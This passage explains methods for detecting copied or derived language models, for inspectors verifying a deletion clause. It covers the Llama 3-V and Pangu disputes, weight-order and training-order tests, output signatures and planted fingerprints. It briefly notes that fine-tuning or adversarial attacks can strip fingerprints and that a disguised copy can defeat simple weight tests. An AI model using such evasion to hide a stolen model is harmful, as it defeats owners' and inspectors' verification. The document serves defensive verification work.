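The team posted its findings in a Hugging Face discussion thread. The two models gave identical answers on 87 percent of 1,000 images of these characters, while every other pair of models tested gave identical answers on none. Llama 3-V misread 236 images, MiniCPM misread 194, and both misread 182. If the errors had been independent, both models would have misread about 46 of the same images (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194), though some of the extra overlap may be due to images that are hard for any reader.

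The wrong answers are more informative. At least one model erred on 248 images (236 + 194 − 182), so both were right on 752. They gave the same answer on about 870, so they made exactly the same mistake on roughly 118. The zero for other pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because those models probably could not read the characters at all.

These figures come from the accusers, but others could check them, because people had downloaded Llama 3-V several thousand times before its page disappeared and the Chinese team put its own copy online. The two students apologised on 3 June, as Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported. They admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, but a borrowed architecture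 would not explain how the model had learned to read unpublished images.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), claims that Huawei converted Qwen into a "mixture of experts", a network in which only some parts run for each token, and then trained it further.

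Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights for attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier tokens. Yoon and colleagues measured the spread of the numbers in each table, plotted it from the first layer to the last, and correlated the curves of different models. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations for the four tables ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models openly derived from others, such as Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had nearly the same curves as the originals.

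Huawei's research laboratory said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code according to the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reusing code could explain the notice even if Huawei copied no weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

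The paper's main weakness is that it gives no false-alarm rate. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Even if none of the other 65 had scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.5 percent at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.955<sup>65</sup> ≈ 0.95). The uncertainty is larger than this because each model appears in eleven pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and by the paper's own account the curves partly reflect a model's architecture. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, which makes the curves smooth and more likely to match by chance. The result justified investigating Huawei's claim but did not establish copying.

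### When inspectors have both sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had already described a better test, which uses the random numbers developers fill a network with before training. The order of the thousands of units in each layer has no meaning, so if two networks started from different random numbers, there is no reason for the fifth unit in one to resemble the fifth unit in the other. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so most units stay in the same position.

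The researchers match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units are in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so with only ten units a perfect match would occur once in 10! = 3,628,800 attempts. The researchers can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if neither model derived from the other.

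The researchers tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's Llama 2. The test correctly classified two models trained on the same data from different random starts as unrelated.

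Someone disguising a copy can defeat this version without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that withstands many disguises and works across different architectures. They could not prove its false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were close to what chance predicts. It still recognised a model after they replaced and retrained part of any one of its 32 layers, and it identified which layers of a larger Llama model had gone into a smaller one. The second test would therefore be better suited than HonestAGI's method to a dispute like the one over Pangu.

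Under a deletion clause, inspectors would rarely have the suspect's weights unless they had seized a drive. More often they could only send questions to a service.

### When inspectors see only the answers

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a way to check whether two services run the same model. The tester sends both the same prompts many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. This could help inspectors confirm that a declared service still runs an approved model. It is much less useful for finding a disguised copy, because a fine-tuned model gives different answers and would look like a different model.

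The method also tends to miss small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it on smaller models with weights rounded to save memory. The method detected the change less than 20 percent of the time, and usually closer to 5 percent. Differences in the software that runs a model could also make two copies look different.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, look for descendants instead. They send a suspected model short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess, and count how often its choice matches that of the possible parent and that of each unrelated "control" model. If the suspected model matches the parent significantly more often than it matches every control, they conclude that it derives from the parent.

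Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 45 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.425 × 0.575 / 3,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 300 prompts, the standard error would be 4 points and the same gap could easily be chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 prompts, they found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of their positive results were correct. Choosing the prompts more carefully reduced the number needed to about 500. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as inspectors usually would, nearly all the positive results were correct.

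The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, more than 90 percent of the positive results in the more varied of the two collections were wrong. Two medical models, for example, may agree because both learned the same vocabulary. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to avoid detection, and an inspector could not assume that.

### The order of the training data

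Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this. The test takes passages from the original model's training data, measures the probability the suspected model assigns to each, and checks whether later passages get higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model's probabilities are independent of the order, even if it was trained on the same texts, and the test can therefore give an exact p-value.

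The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.05 takes about 12,600 passages to reach a p-value of 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in 100 million. At 64 tokens each, that is about 800,000 tokens. A correlation of 0.01 would take 25 times as many.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, sending each between 100,000 and 5 million tokens. The p-value was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers also obtained a p-value below 10<sup>−4</sup> for a model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the part of its training they tested, though this took 256 million tokens of queries.

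They also found that a widely used research model was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states. Inspectors could check a laboratory's declared training data in a similar way. The method works even with a service that returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers.

### The shape of the probabilities

Some services also return the probability of each possible next token, which allows a quicker test of whether an answer came from a particular model. Just before its final step, a typical language model scales its internal list of numbers to a fixed length, which puts the list on a sphere. The final weights stretch and rotate that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Every set of probabilities the model produces lies on this same ellipse once converted to logarithms and centred.

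In two dimensions, suppose one model's final weights stretch a circle of radius 1 by a factor of 3 horizontally and 2 vertically. Its outputs satisfy x²/9 + y²/4 = 1. The point (1.8, 1.6) fits, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If another model stretches the circle by factors of 4 and 1, its outputs satisfy x²/16 + y² = 1. For the same point, the left side is about 2.76 instead of 1, so the point did not come from that model.

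Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested four open-weight models. Outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to those of the other models. One generated token was enough to identify the model, and the method could even distinguish a finished model from its second-to-last checkpoint.

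That precision makes it unsuitable for finding modified copies, because further training changes the ellipse. It would be more useful for checking whether a particular output came from an approved model. A neutral body needs only the final layer's weights to do this, and an outsider would find the output hard to fake. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries needed to reconstruct the ellipse of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost more than $150,000, not counting the much harder computation that follows. But when they wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave any access to these probabilities, and only for a few models.

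### Planted fingerprints

The bamboo slips made a model recognisable by accident, but a developer can also do this deliberately, usually by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect service gives that reply, the developer has strong evidence that the service is running a copy of the model.

Further training can remove such a fingerprint. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compared three schemes on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Its own fingerprint is a statistical pattern in the model's answers on a chosen kind of topic. After fine-tuning, this pattern was still always detectable, while the two older fingerprints mostly failed. *KinGuard* (2026), which also avoids fixed replies, trains a model on specially written texts and later measures how well the model continues them. It was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion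 weights.

Developers generally test their own schemes on fairly small models, and the results may not hold against a determined opponent. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that defeated many existing fingerprints with high success rates.

A fingerprint added on the day a model is declared under a treaty would also be missing from any copy made earlier. A party planning to cheat would know this, so inspectors could not rely on a fingerprint to find its hidden copy. Fingerprints are more useful for detecting theft. If State B had planted a secret fingerprint in its model during training, it might recognise that model in a service run by State A.

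### Distilled successors

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, the model whose answers it learned from, so their tests should find no connection between the two. The distilled model also has its own ellipse, different from its teacher's. It picks up a fingerprint planted in the teacher only if the fingerprint happened to appear in the answers it learned from.

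Comparing two models' answers could show that they are similar but not why. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. Their test might in principle detect distillation, since what a student model learns depends partly on what its teacher memorised. However, they developed it on models that had been fine-tuned or further trained, where the signal comes from the original weights.

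Shared mistakes may be better evidence. Suppose inspectors record 50 rare errors that the original model makes, and find that an unrelated model has a 2 percent chance of making each one. They would expect an unrelated model to make one of the 50. If the errors are independent, the probability that a suspected student would make at least ten of them by chance is about one in 20 million. But two models may make the same error because both were trained on the same website, and text written by the original may have entered the student's training data accidentally.

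Inspectors would therefore need other records to show deliberate distillation, such as logs of millions of requests to the teacher model or a training set full of its answers. A laboratory that distilled its own model might have made those requests internally, leaving no customer account to examine.

### One guilty service in 10,000

Inspectors who screened every public AI service would mostly be testing innocent ones. Suppose there are 10,000 services, one of which runs the forbidden model. The test detects a real case 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. On average it produces 0.8 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so the chance that a flagged service is guilty is:

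0.8 / (0.8 + 10) ≈ 7 percent

This is also why the accuracy Nikolić and colleagues measured would not carry over to a search of this kind. In their larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others, so most positive results were bound to be correct.

If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, requiring both tests to flag a service reduces the expected number of false alarms from 10 to 0.01. The expected number of correct alarms falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that a service flagged twice is guilty rises to 0.64 / 0.65 ≈ 98 percent. However, inspectors would miss 36 percent of guilty services instead of 20 percent.

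More questions of the same kind would not be an independent second test. If a service resembles the forbidden model because both learned from the same medical journals, a new set of medical prompts will flag it again. If half of the first test's false alarms recur, five innocent services remain, and the chance that a flagged service is guilty is only 0.64 / 5.64 ≈ 11 percent. Inspectors should follow a comparison of answers with a different kind of evidence, such as the order of the training data.

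That second test could be strict enough to use for the whole search. With a false-alarm rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, inspectors would expect 0.0001 false alarms in 10,000 services. At 5 million tokens per service, they would send 50 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. However, the p-value accounts only for alarms that arise by chance, not for those caused by a wrong list of training data or by a service that lawfully uses a declared descendant of the same model. Inspectors should therefore question the operator after an alarm, and the operator may also claim that someone else stole the copy and sold it on.

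### A model that nobody outside can question

These tests don't help if the holder uses the model only in secret. An intelligence agency running a model on 16 chips has no reason to offer it to the public, so a screening of 10,000 services would not include it.

Some of its text might still reach the outside world, for instance in propaganda or published software. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to trace a model from text alone. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens even for an unmodified model, so a few social media posts would not be enough. A second method needed only a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training with the data in a different order. For the hypothetical laboratory's main model, repeating the last 1 percent would take 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>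 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft would allow for any training run. The tester would also need one of the checkpoints destroyed under the deletion clause.

### What to keep for comparison

Most of the other tests also compare the suspect with the original in some way. If a party honestly destroys every copy, inspectors lose the means to recognise a copy that somebody else kept. They would have to collect something from the model before its deletion:

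| What inspectors keep | What they could test later | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hash of the weights | Whether a file they find is an exact copy | It can't identify a changed copy or a service |
| Stored answers to secret prompts | Whether a service derives from the model | An operator sees the prompts when inspectors use them |
| The final layer's weights | Whether probabilities came from the unmodified model | Further training changes the ellipse |
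| A sample of training passages and their order | Whether a service derives from the model, even after much further training | Researchers have tested this on much smaller models |
| A sealed copy | All of the above, and a direct comparison of weights | A usable copy continues to exist |

Stored answers take up little space. Nikolić and colleagues note that a tester can reuse the parent's answers for many suspects, but only if nobody is trying to cheat. Inspectors could instead record 300,000 answers, enough for 100 tests that each use a new set of 3,000 prompts. They could not ask the parent anything new. That rules out methods such as one in *DiFR* (2025), in which the tester runs a trusted copy and compares each answer from the service with about 100 from that copy.

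A hash of the stored answers ensures that no party can replace them later. But if the hash is of the weights themselves, then after deletion only someone who has kept the file, in breach of the agreement, can show what the hash stood for.

A sample of the training order is probably the best reference to keep under a deletion clause. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million passages of 64 tokens each. For the hypothetical laboratory, that would be about 0.0002 percent of its 30 trillion training tokens, or roughly 250 megabytes of text, which is too little to rebuild the model. A laboratory that wants to protect its data could disclose only the order of public material, such as Wikipedia articles.

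Inspectors can also check the sample before the model is deleted, when a false sample is much easier to correct. They run the test on the declared model, and if the laboratory has invented the order, the correlation will be missing.

A sealed copy of the model in a jointly locked vault is the most complete reference, and the only one inspectors could use with tests invented later. But each new query would require reopening the vault, which is risky. Inspectors would therefore do better to collect the model's answers and the training sample before sealing the file, and to open the vault only for cases that these cannot settle.
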